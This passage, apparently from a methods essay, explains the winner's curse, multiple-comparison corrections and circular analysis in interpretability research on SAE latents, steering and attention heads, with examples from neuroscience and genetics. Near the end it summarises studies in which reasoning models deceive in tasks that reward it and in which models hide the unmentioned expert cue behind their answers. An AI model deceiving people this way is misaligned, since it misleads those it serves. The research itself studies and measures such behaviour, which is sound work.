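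In a real search the features have different true effects, and a strict threshold favours those with larger ones, but their estimates can still be far too high. In the earlier example, the true effects of 10,000 features have a spread of 1 point and are measured with a noise of 2 points. The Bonferroni threshold is 9.1 points, and a feature that just passes it has a true effect of about 1.8 points on average, so its estimate is about five times too high. Every feature in this example has some effect, so the estimate is exaggerated even though a false discovery is impossible.

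Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents had 56% daughters, compared with 48% for everyone else. The difference of 8 percentage points had a standard error of 3.3 points and a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would be eight times too large on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

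The calculation needs a guess at the true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate is the number in doubt. Medical researchers can often base this guess on earlier trials, but there are none for a newly found SAE latent. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised to read that Gelman now sees the calculations mainly as a rhetorical device and would not use them in practice, since the 2014 article recommends them for both planning studies and interpreting results. The calculations still show how badly a significant result from a small study can mislead.

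### Counting the candidates

The Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections both depend on $K$, the number of candidates, which should include every result the team would have been willing to report. If a team steers with 1,000 features at five strengths, scores the answers with two metrics, tries three wordings of the prompts, and then publishes the best combination, it has searched 30,000 candidates rather than 1,000. The Bonferroni threshold then rises from 16 points to 19. Trying several layers or token positions multiplies the number of candidates again.

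The search also includes choices that never appear in the paper, such as a metric that the team tried and dropped after finding no effect. It also includes any wording that the team would have tried next if the current one had failed.

Screening makes it less obvious how many tests to correct for. OpenAI's team ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their activity had risen and steered with the top 1,000. If the errors in such a ranking are independent of the errors in the steering results, the correction only needs to cover the 1,000, because a useless latent that passes the screen is no more likely than any other to look good when steered. If a team uses the same noisy data for both steps, the correction must cover all 2.1 million, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 4.1 standard errors to 5.6.

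Correlation between candidates, by contrast, reduces the effective number of tests. Two candidates that always rise and fall together amount to a single test. Steering with one feature at two similar strengths gives nearly the same result twice, and large SAE dictionaries often contain several latents for closely related things. The Bonferroni correction is still valid when candidates are correlated, but it is stricter than necessary. Bennett and colleagues make this point about neighbouring voxels and recommend methods that set the threshold from the data.

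One such method is permutation. In a search like Yu and Olson's, the team would shuffle the labels "hazardous" and "harmless" among the proteins, recompute every latent's score, and record the largest. After a thousand shuffles, it would set the threshold at the value that the largest score exceeded only 5% of the time. Because each shuffle applies to all latents at once, the shuffled data keep the correlations between latents, and a dictionary full of near-duplicates gets a lower threshold.

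A rough count is often good enough, because the threshold rises slowly with $K$. If the effective number of candidates is 3,000, the Bonferroni threshold is 4.3 standard errors. Counting 30,000 candidates instead raises it to 4.8, while counting only 1 lowers it to 1.96.

### A network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the salmon demonstration with BERT, Google's 2018 language model. The experimenters replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and extracted the main directions of variation at every layer. They then tested whether each direction correlated with the review being positive or negative. Many combinations of layer and direction were significant at the 0.05 level.

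The paper deliberately applies no correction for multiple comparisons and says these weak correlations should disappear under Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg. It calls this the easy case. A harder case came from probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. At every layer of the trained BERT, a probe predicted a review's sentiment far better than chance, and this result would survive any correction. But the probe's accuracy was not significantly better at any layer than that of the same kind of probe on 100 randomised copies of BERT.

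This is probably because much of a review's sentiment can be read off its words, and information about the words survives a pass through random layers. The probe's success was real, but it was weak evidence that BERT had learned to compute sentiment. A p-value applies only to the hypothesis being tested, which here was that the activations carry information about sentiment. Randomised networks can serve as a control when testing whether the model learned to compute it.

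### Knockoffs

Latents in a dictionary are usually correlated, and a latent may track a property only because it tends to be active at the same time as another latent that tracks it. Knockoffs, a statistical method for problems with many correlated variables, address this by giving each variable a decoy. The decoys have the same correlations with one another and with the other variables as the originals do, but they contain no extra information about the outcome.

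Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was to find latents associated with the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active latents, generated a decoy for each, and fitted one regression to all 1,024 variables. The score of a latent is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its decoy's:

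$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about sentiment, it is as likely to lose to its decoy as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive scores are due to luck. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed, so at most 11 latents had a score of −0.158 or lower.

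The guarantee depends on knowing the joint distribution of the latents, because otherwise the decoys will not match them. Enkhbayar generated the decoys as if the latents were normally distributed. A normal distribution describes SAE latents poorly, because they are never negative and most are zero on most inputs, so the true FDR could be above 10%. The selection also used only one random draw of decoys, and another draw would probably give a somewhat different list.

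Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the latents carry information about sentiment and that 75% do not. The second claim doesn't follow, because a latent can fail the test when the sample is too small or when another latent already carries the same information. Enkhbayar also describes the latents with the most negative scores as actively misleading, but latents that add nothing are expected to get negative scores under this method. The result doesn't cover the 32,256 latents that the screening removed, some of which may be rarely active but informative. The 129 latents are associated with the sentiment of the sentences, but Enkhbayar acknowledges that they may not affect what the model writes, since the study didn't intervene on the model.

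### When everything becomes significant

More data makes estimates more accurate, but it also makes smaller effects statistically significant. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) shows how this can ruin a search over SAE latents. The paper considers randomised experiments in which nobody knows beforehand what the treatment will change. The researchers film or photograph the subjects, run the images through a vision model with an SAE, and test every latent for a difference between treated and untreated subjects.

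A treatment shifts more latents than those for the behaviours it affects, because latents are entangled in practice. A latent that mainly stands for something else also responds slightly to the affected behaviour, so its average differs slightly between the groups. With $n$ subjects, this difference measured in standard errors grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, while the Bonferroni threshold for $m$ latents stays at roughly $\sqrt{2\ln m}$. With enough subjects, every entangled latent passes the threshold. The same happens with a fixed number of subjects if the treatment's effect is strong enough.

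A steering experiment can run into the same problem. Suppose a feature raises the rate of harmful answers by 0.4 points, and the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 40 points. With 100 prompts, the effect is a tenth of a standard error, which is too small to detect. With about 210,000 independent prompts, it would pass the Bonferroni threshold for 12,288 features. The effect would be real and the estimate accurate, but the effect would be too small to matter. Most parts of a network are connected to most later parts, so few features will have an effect of exactly zero, and a team with plenty of data should ask how large an effect is instead of whether it exists.

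Mencattini and colleagues propose a method called Neural Effect Search for separating the main latents from the entangled ones.

1. Test every latent with a Bonferroni correction.
2. Among those that pass, keep only the one with the largest effect.
3. Test the remaining latents again, this time comparing treated and untreated subjects for whom the chosen latent has similar activity.
4. Repeat until no further latent passes.

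The researchers tested Neural Effect Search on photographs of celebrities, choosing the images so that an imaginary treatment changed two visible attributes. As the sample grew, every method found the two correct latents, but ordinary tests, FDR control and Bonferroni also returned more and more entangled ones. When the researchers gave each method the true number of effects, two, Neural Effect Search usually found both. The other methods found the stronger effect and then selected latents entangled with it, so they missed the weaker one.

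In a real experiment with 44 videos of ants, the method returned two of 4,608 latents. One corresponded to grooming, which earlier studies had shown to change under the treatment. The other corresponded to a coloured mark in the background of some videos, which was correlated with the treatment by chance because the experiment was so small. Mencattini and colleagues regard this as a success because the pattern was in the data and an expert can easily dismiss it. They had also switched off the Bonferroni correction because of the small sample, so the result had no protection against false discoveries.

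The method assumes that the images capture whatever the treatment changes, that the vision model preserves this information, and that the SAE separates the effects almost completely. Mencattini and colleagues call the last assumption their strongest and recommend the method only for finding hypotheses that experts may have missed.

### DISCO

Some searches look for patterns in what a model does without looking inside it. A language model often runs the search, proposing hypotheses such as "the model draws orange cats in at least 40% of its pictures of cats in kitchens" and then querying the model being studied to check them. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how reliable such searches are by trying to replicate each reported pattern with 100 new queries. For methods that let the language model judge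 which patterns to report, they estimated false discovery rates between 0.4 and 1.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a poor fit here because the hypotheses can be correlated in any way and the search adapts to what it finds. Madras and colleagues use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the pattern doesn't exist. It is like the money a gambler has left after betting a dollar that the pattern exists, in a game that is fair or unfavorable to the gambler if it doesn't. The gambler can bet the winnings again on new data, so e-values from successive rounds multiply. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is $E = 0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 5, and three such rounds give 125.

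With $K$ hypotheses, the e-value version of Benjamini-Hochberg reports the largest set of $R$ hypotheses that all have e-values of at least $K/(\alpha R)$. For every reported hypothesis, $1/R$ is therefore at most $\alpha E_i/K$. Since each false discovery adds $1/R$ to the false share,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{false share}] \le \sum_{i\ \text{false}} \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[E_i]}{K} \le \alpha$$

This holds for any correlation between the hypotheses, but the method requires stronger evidence than Benjamini-Hochberg. Reporting 10 of 100 hypotheses at $\alpha = 0.1$ requires an e-value of 100 for each of the 10, which takes a p-value of 0.000025 in a single round. Benjamini-Hochberg would accept a p-value of 0.01.

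Madras and colleagues first added this step to the existing methods, using half of the queries for the search and half for fresh tests. The FDR fell to around the target of 0.1, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Part of this loss occurs because the proof requires $K$ to be fixed in advance, so a team that allows for 200 hypotheses but tests only 50 uses a threshold four times as strict as necessary.

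Their own method, DISCO, uses the number of hypotheses actually tested. This number can depend on the results, so the proof above no longer works, and repairing it requires four conditions.

- The search must stop testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a ceiling or after a fixed number of rounds.
- Whatever chooses the next hypothesis may see only which broad range each e-value falls in, not the model's outputs.
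- The distribution of the p-values for a non-existent pattern must be known.
- Each answer from the tested model must depend only on the current query, not on earlier ones.

The researchers can enforce the first two conditions, and the last one holds for any model that keeps no memory between queries. In experiments on five text and image tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee and kept the FDR below 0.1. Its guarantee is slightly weaker than the usual one because it holds with a probability of about 97% on average. Madras and colleagues also warn that a pattern may hold only for prompts generated the way the search generated them, and new queries from the same generator would not reveal this.

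The same approach should work for steering, where each hypothesis would be that one feature raises the rate of some behaviour. But it would not give accurate effect sizes. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis when the evidence is strong, which tends to happen just after a lucky round, so the estimate at that point is usually too high.

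## Choosing and measuring on the same data

Circular analysis, also called double dipping, means choosing a candidate because of its result and then measuring that result on the same data. Any luck that helped the candidate get chosen also inflates its reported effect.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) gives a more exact criterion. An analysis is circular if the reported result would depend statistically on the score used for choosing even when there is no real effect. A team can therefore choose and measure on the same data if the result would be independent of that score when there is no real effect. Using two different scores is not enough to avoid circularity, because they may still be statistically dependent.

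### Shared noise

Let $u$ be the error in the score a team uses to choose a candidate and $v$ the error in the score it reports, with a correlation of $r$ between the two. If the errors are normal and independent between candidates, the average error in the reported effect is

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid \text{chosen}] = r\,\sigma_v\,L$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard error of the reported score and $L$ is the winner's average luck in the choosing score, in standard errors.

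In the earlier example of 10,000 features with a noise of 2 points, the winner's luck averaged 6.9 points, or 3.4 standard errors. If a team reports the same score it used to choose the feature, $r = 1$ and it overstates the effect by all 6.9 points. If it chooses by a different score with the same ratio of noise to signal, it overstates the effect by 2.1 points when $r$ is 0.3 and by nothing when $r$ is zero.

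Only the errors in the two scores can cause this bias. A strong relationship between the true values behind the scores causes none, and it is useful because the team can then use the choosing score to find features with large true effects.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated brain scan. They made a block of 100 voxels equally active under two conditions, A and B, and inactive under two others, C and D. They located the block by searching for voxels that were more active under A than under D, with a proper correction for multiple comparisons. Then they used the same data to compare A with B in the voxels they had found. The true difference was zero, but a test at the 0.05 level found more activity under A in 20 of 100 simulations. Noise in the measurements for A had helped determine which voxels at the edge of the block were included, and the same noise biased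 the comparison with B. If all the conditions are equally noisy, the errors in A − D and A − B have a correlation of 0.5. Correcting for multiple comparisons could not prevent this error, because the search had correctly found an active region.

Splitting the data after choosing features doesn't help either. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with data from a real experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to choose voxels that distinguished any two conditions, then trained a classifier on one half of the data and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task more than 90% of the time, but the same procedure did about as well on random numbers. When the researchers chose the voxels without using the test half, accuracy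 fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the task. An interpretability team would make the same mistake if it picked latents using all its prompts and then trained and tested a probe on separate halves.

### Choosing by activity and measuring by ablation

A team may rank latents by how active they are on prompts that show a behaviour, then ablate the top ones on the same prompts. Activity and ablation effects have different units, but both depend on which prompts the team happened to draw.

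If a latent is active on 5% of relevant prompts, and ablating it lowers the rate of harmful answers by 20 points on those prompts and does nothing on the rest, its true average effect is 1 point. A sample of 100 prompts contains five on which the latent is active on average, but it may contain ten. In that sample, the latent looks twice as active as it is, which moves it up the ranking, and ablating it lowers the rate of harmful answers by 2 points instead of 1. The two errors are perfectly correlated, so ranking latents by activity and then measuring their effects by ablation on the same sample removes none of the bias.

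The team could avoid this by reporting the effect per active prompt, which is 20 points in any sample. In a real model, the effect would also vary with how strongly the latent is active, so some of the luck shared by the selection and the measurement would probably remain.

Scores that look unrelated can share noise too. Suppose a team picks latents for their overall activity, adding the average on harmful prompts, $\hat{A}$, to the average on harmless ones, $\hat{B}$. It then reports the difference between the two averages. A high sum seems to say nothing about which average is larger. But if activity has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups, and the groups contain $n_A$ and $n_B$ independent prompts, the covariance of the errors is

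$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{A}+\hat{B},\ \hat{A}-\hat{B}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_A} - \frac{\sigma^2}{n_B}$$

The correlation between the errors in the sum and the difference is zero only if the groups are the same size. With 100 harmful and 400 harmless prompts, it is 0.6. The average over the smaller group is noisier, so a latent with a high sum usually has an average on the harmful prompts that is too high by chance, and it will seem to respond more strongly to them. With the group sizes reversed, it would seem to respond more strongly to harmless prompts. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn about this case because brain researchers often assumed that such a pair of comparisons was safe. Equal group sizes solve the problem only if activity is equally variable in both groups.

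### Choosing by a predictor

A team can keep selection and measurement from sharing noise by choosing features with a score that doesn't use the test prompts. Some of these scores use only the weights of the model and the SAE, and others use only statistics from unrelated text.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) used such scores to predict which features steer cleanly. Steering with a feature can push the output in different directions on different texts, and it can disturb features unrelated to the intended change. Researchers normally discover these problems only by steering. Duan tried to predict them from properties such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it is active together with others, and how strongly its direction affects next-token scores.

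1. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, on short passages from Wikipedia, and recorded two scores. Stability measures how consistently the feature changes the logits in the same direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. Collateral is the number of later features that move noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the logits.
2. A regression on some of the features learned to predict these scores from the properties known in advance.
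3. Duan ranked the remaining features by how cleanly the regression expected them to steer, and took 25 to 32 from the top and as many from the bottom, keeping to features with similar predicted effect sizes.
4. Duan steered with both groups on passages that had played no part in the earlier steps.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral, predicted clean | Collateral, predicted messy |
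|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The last step used new features and new passages, so luck from the first round of steering could not inflate these differences. Five of the eight comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, when chance alone would produce 0.4 on average. Some differences were small, though. In Gemma, the predicted-clean features had only 4% less collateral, and part of that gap may be due to a slight difference in how strongly the two groups changed the logits.

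Fresh passages don't remove the multiple comparisons problem. The collateral result for GPT-2 small remained significant under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure but not under a stricter correction. Summarising the results can also reintroduce circularity. If a reader picks whichever of the two scores improved more for each model, the chosen number will be slightly too high because it was selected and measured on the same passages.

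The most informative property differed between models. For GPT-2 small it was how much a feature's neighbours crowd its direction, and for Gemma it was the length of the vector that the SAE uses to detect the feature. A team working on another model would therefore have to refit the regression and test the result on fresh passages.

Anthropic's attempt to predict steering from a feature's connections is a similar case. In each group of three to five similar-looking features, steering only one changed the answer, and a language model ranked the features to predict which one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the right feature's average rank was 0.457 when the language model was given only the text on which each feature was most active, and 0.355 when it was also given the words the feature promotes and its connections to later features. The connections depend on the model's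 weights and on how often features are active together in general, so they should share almost no noise with a steering test on a new prompt. A weak predictor like this will often pick the wrong feature, but the choice will not bias the effect the team then measures.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers seldom know in advance which layer to steer or how strongly, so they try several settings and report the one that works best. The score used to choose the setting is then also the score they report, so the same noise affects both the choice and the reported result.

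The bias may still be small, because all the settings share some luck, such as a set of prompts that is easy to steer at every strength, and shared luck doesn't affect which setting wins. For $k$ settings with the same true effect, a standard error of $s$, and a correlation of $c$ between their errors, the average overstatement is

$$e_k\, s\,\sqrt{1-c}$$

where $e_k$ is again the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. With five strengths and a standard error of 4 points, the overstatement is 4.7 points if the errors are independent and 1.5 points if their correlation is 0.9. If the true effects differ, the best setting wins more often on merit and the overstatement is smaller.

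The correlation is probably high when the score comes directly from the logits. It is lower when the model writes new answers at each strength, because the luck in one batch of answers doesn't carry over to the next.

Limits on side effects create another bias. The steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B described earlier allowed at most 10% of answers to be incoherent. Suppose the true rate at some strength is 12%. A test with 100 answers will still show 10% or less about a third of the time, and the team may then choose this strength and report a rate that is too low.

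A team can avoid choosing a setting by reporting every one it tried. Duan did this for GPT-2 small, reporting results at three strengths. The features predicted to be clean were more stable at all three, but their advantage in collateral faded at the highest strength.

### Puzzlingly high correlations in brain scans

A dispute in 2009 drew wide attention to circular analysis in neuroscience. Researchers had been reporting very high correlations between people's emotions or personality and their brain activity, measured with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. In one study of 13 people, distress at social rejection correlated at 0.88 with activity in one brain region.

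Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, thought that many such correlations were too high to be plausible. Measurement error lowers the correlation that researchers can expect to observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

The reliability of a measure is roughly its correlation with a repeat of itself. Vul and colleagues estimated reliability at no more than about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. Even a perfect relationship between the two should then give an observed correlation of only about 0.75.

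Vul and colleagues found 55 articles with correlations of this kind, asked the researchers how they had calculated them, and received answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had computed a separate correlation for each voxel, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues tried this method on simulated noise, with ten people and 10,000 voxels. At a threshold of 0.01, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass in a group of ten, so the method was bound to report a high correlation even though none existed.

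The practice was common in the wider field. Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them. They could not tell whether another 20 had one. They did not conclude that these papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not rest on the circular result and the distortion may be small.

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman (a co-author of the study on social rejection), Berkman and Wager (2009) defended the criticised studies. They argued that searching the whole brain with a corrected threshold is a valid way to find regions with a real correlation. They accepted that the reported correlations were biased upwards, but used the survey by Vul and colleagues to estimate the bias at a modest 0.12. They also showed that noise alone would rarely produce large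 correlations in studies of typical size.

In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation exists. They objected to the reported sizes, which some researchers had clearly taken at face value. For example, one article had compared the 74% of variance that brain activity seemed to explain with 16% for a questionnaire. They also pointed out that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 averaged only 12 participants, compared with the typical 18.

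They rejected the estimate of 0.12 because the bias depends on each study's noise, sample size and true effect. The estimate also compares circular studies with different, non-circular ones, whose results may be inflated too if journals favour significant findings. In the only direct reanalysis they knew of, which used separate data for choosing and measuring, the correlation fell from about 0.81 to 0.56, or from 66% to 31% of variance explained. This case shows that the bias can be much larger than 0.12, though a single case can't establish the typical bias.

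Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. This is largely compatible with the first explanation, because choosing and measuring on the same data lets luck inflate the estimate, and the sample size and threshold determine by how much. Small studies tended to report larger correlations even in the articles without circular analysis, which suggests that selective publication also contributed.

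### Genetics and psychology

Geneticists face the same problem when they search the genome for variants that affect a disease. With about a million variants to test, they usually require a p-value below $5 \times 10^{-8}$, which means an estimate at least 5.45 standard errors from zero. A variant with a true effect of 4 standard errors will pass only 7% of the time. When it does, its estimate will average 5.9 standard errors, or 1.47 times the true effect. A follow-up study of the same size would, on average, find an effect about a third smaller, but the result would still be significant at the 0.05 level 98% of the time. Geneticists should therefore expect estimates to shrink after the first report even when the variant does affect the disease.

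Several hundred psychologists measured such declines in the Reproducibility Project by repeating 100 studies that three journals had published in 2008. Their group, the Open Science Collaboration, reported in 2015 that the average effect, expressed as a correlation, had fallen from 0.40 to 0.20, and that 83% of the effects were smaller in the replication. Only 36% of the replications found a significant effect in the original direction, and 53% of the original estimates fell outside the replication's 95% confidence interval.

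Hung and Fithian (2019) argue in *Statistical Methods for Replicability Assessment* that selection alone could have produced figures like these, which many commentators saw as evidence of a crisis. Of the 100 original results, 91 were significant at the 0.05 level. Journals prefer significant results, and the replication teams mostly chose significant ones to repeat. Hung and Fithian simulated pairs of studies in which both studies had the same true effect, and kept only the pairs whose first study was significant.

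If every study has a true effect of 1.55 standard errors, 66% of replications will not be significant in the original direction, and 83% of the replication estimates will be smaller than the originals. These numbers almost match the project's, even though fewer than one in a thousand of the original studies would have the wrong sign. The match is incomplete because only about 22% of the original estimates would fall outside the replication's confidence interval. Smaller true effects or more precise replications would raise that percentage.

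The simulation shows that the project's headline figures are not evidence of any problem beyond selection, but it doesn't rule out other problems. To look for them, Hung and Fithian adjusted for the fact that only significant original estimates were included. Of 46 pairs of studies, 18 differed significantly before the adjustment and seven after it, while chance would produce about two. Their cautious estimate is that 35% of the true effects declined, with a 90% confidence interval from 11% to 100%.

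Hung and Fithian suggest that another kind of selection could cause part of the remaining decline. The true effect may vary with uncontrolled circumstances, and a study is more likely to reach significance when those circumstances make the effect large. A replication under ordinary circumstances would then find a smaller effect, even if both studies measured their effects without error.

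## What happens when selected features are measured again

In six studies from 2026, researchers searched a language model for parts tied to a behaviour, then measured those parts on data they had not used to choose them. Only three of the studies report the effect on both sets of data. The other three show whether the effect was still large on the new data, but not exactly how much it had shrunk.

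### Scores that fell

Robbani's search of Mistral-7B allows the most detailed comparison. For each of six pairs of attributes, such as age and party, Robbani scored 1,089 locations by the rank correlation between the distances among groups in the activations and the distances among those groups in the survey answers. For every pair, the best-scoring location was an attention head, so each winner was the best of 1,024 heads.

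Robbani then measured the winners again in two ways. To test them on new wording, Robbani chose the head using three versions of the prompt and scored it on a fourth. To test them on new demographic groups, Robbani chose the head using a random half of the groups, scored it on the other half, and took the median score over 200 such splits.

| Attributes | Average head | Best head, selecting data | New wording | New groups |
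|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Education and income | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Religion and party | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Race and party | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Race and ideology | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Race and religion | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

All twelve new scores are 0.05 to 0.24 lower than the originals. The score of the winner for race and religion fell by more than half on new groups.

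These declines measure the winner's curse only roughly. A search that uses half the groups is more likely to pick a worse head than a search that uses all of them. The original scores also average the activations over four wordings, while the score on new wording comes from just one, which makes it less reliable. Both differences would lower the new scores even without selection bias. On the other hand, some of the luck that raised the original scores can also raise the new ones, because the test with new wording reuses the same groups and the test with new groups reuses the same wording.

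Robbani ran a permutation test with 2,000 shuffles of the group labels. With shuffled labels, the best of 1,024 heads scored 0.21 to 0.32 on average, depending on the attributes, and the 95th percentile of its scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.46. The heads selected with the real labels exceeded the 95th percentile for all six pairs, though only narrowly for race and religion (p = 0.016).

The same search in another model, Qwen3-8B, covered 1,152 heads. On new wording, the score of the top head for religion and party barely changed, from 0.57 to 0.56, but the score of the top head for age and party fell from 0.78 to 0.49. For race and religion, the result was not significant after correcting for the size of the search.

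All these scores describe how the activations are arranged, not what happens when someone changes them. One head in layer 11 of Mistral-7B scored well for all six pairs of attributes. Robbani patched that head alone in tests on three of the pairs, and the model's answers never moved significantly towards those of the target group.

An intervention effect disappeared altogether in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), which studies whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate at which three models gave that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, the models rarely mentioned the expert.

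They might still have used the expert's opinion without mentioning it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in the activations that encode which option the expert had named, and erased the activations' component along them. The score is how far this moved the model's prediction for the first token of the explanation, divided by how far the prediction moved when the expert named a different option. A score of 1 means that both moved it equally far.

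In Llama-3.2-1B, the score was 0.0018 on the data set aside for final design choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035. Neither of two control directions had a clear effect on the same data. A team that stopped there could have reported a statistically significant effect supported by two controls. But on the test data, the score was −0.0006, with an interval from −0.0013 to 0.0001.

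The choice of layer probably didn't cause this decline. Eftekharizadeh used a third set of data to choose the layer where a direction most accurately recovered the expert's option, without looking at the effect of erasing that direction. But the study covered several models and two kinds of intervention, and readers tend to notice whichever early result looks favourable. The two estimates differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance usually produces between two samples. The intervals may be too narrow, since they account for the choice of questions but apparently not for error in fitting the directions.

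Another search in the same study also gave a weaker result the second time. Eftekharizadeh ranked components by how much they carried the expert's influence into the explanation. On one set of questions, the top components carried 2.42 times as much as the same number of randomly chosen components. On an independent set of questions, the ratio was 1.85, below the minimum of 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance.

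### Effects that stayed large

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) searched the 144 heads of GPT-2 small for those that help it copy. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, so the right continuation is the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts, using half to choose heads and the other half to test the chosen heads. A head's score is how far the log-probability of the right word falls, in nats, when the head is zero-ablated. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

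Huang took the five heads with the largest effects on the first half. On the second half, ablating one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind matched the chosen five.

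Huang doesn't report the five heads' effect on the half used to choose them, but the decline was probably tiny, because the rank correlation between the two halves was 0.974 over all 144 heads. In the normal model described earlier, the correlation between two equally noisy measurements equals the fraction of a winner's lead over the average candidate that should remain on new data. If the rank correlation is a fair guide to this fraction, the five heads should have kept about 97% of their lead, so their effect on the half used to choose them would have been about 0.42 nats. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.957 and the chosen heads averaged 0.586 nats on held-out prompts, compared with 0.080 for random sets.

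Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, also found that selected heads kept large effects. They gave four reasoning models tasks that reward deception, such as playing a bluffing card game, selling a used car and guiding someone through a maze for a fee per instruction. They cut each chain of reasoning after various sentences and sampled 50 continuations from each point. They counted a sentence as a commitment to deception if adding it raised the share of deceptive continuations by more than 30 percentage points.

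They then looked for the heads behind these sentences.

1. They took a deceptive sentence and an honest continuation from the same point in the reasoning.
2. They ranked the heads with a fast approximation of how much patching each one, from the honest text into the deceptive text, would lower the probability of the deceptive sentence.
3. On prompts from the card game, they patched the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and kept the smallest set that cut the probability per token by at least 50%.
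4. They froze this set and tested it on new prompts from the card game and on the four other tasks.

The sets contained 8 to 128 of the roughly 800 to 1,900 heads in each model. On new card-game prompts, they cut the probability by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. Random sets of the same size usually cut it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in one model, GPT-OSS-20B.

The main results report only that the effect on the prompts used for selection met the 50% threshold. At least one set fell to 45.5% on new prompts, so its effect shrank by at least 4.5 points. Some decline is expected with a threshold rule like this. Other sets stayed well above the threshold. On the four other tasks, the reductions ranged from 30.7% to 77.3%. The highest reduction was for GPT-OSS-20B and exceeded every result on new card-game prompts, so this model's heads had at least as much effect outside the task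 used to select them.

The jumps in deception are selected estimates too. Each one has a standard error of up to 10 points, and only those above 30 points count, so the reported jumps are probably somewhat too large. To check that 50 continuations were enough, Merrill and Srivastava generated 100 and compared random draws of 50 with the full set. The average difference was 3.3 points. But the 50 were part of the 100, so the two estimates shared much of their luck. The variance of the difference is

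$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{50}-\frac{1}{100}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{100}$$

while the variance of a 50-sample estimate around the true rate is $\sigma^2/50$. The typical error is therefore about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the check suggests, or 4.7 points.

Another example is *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn to handle repeated names. On held-out prompts, a selected set of copying heads had an effect of 1.092, while the effects of 200 control sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. The control heads came from the same layers and resembled the selected heads in six respects, including where they attend and their output strength. On a version of the task with three names, the selected heads had an effect of 0.410, and the controls again stayed below 0.06.

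### Gains too small to check

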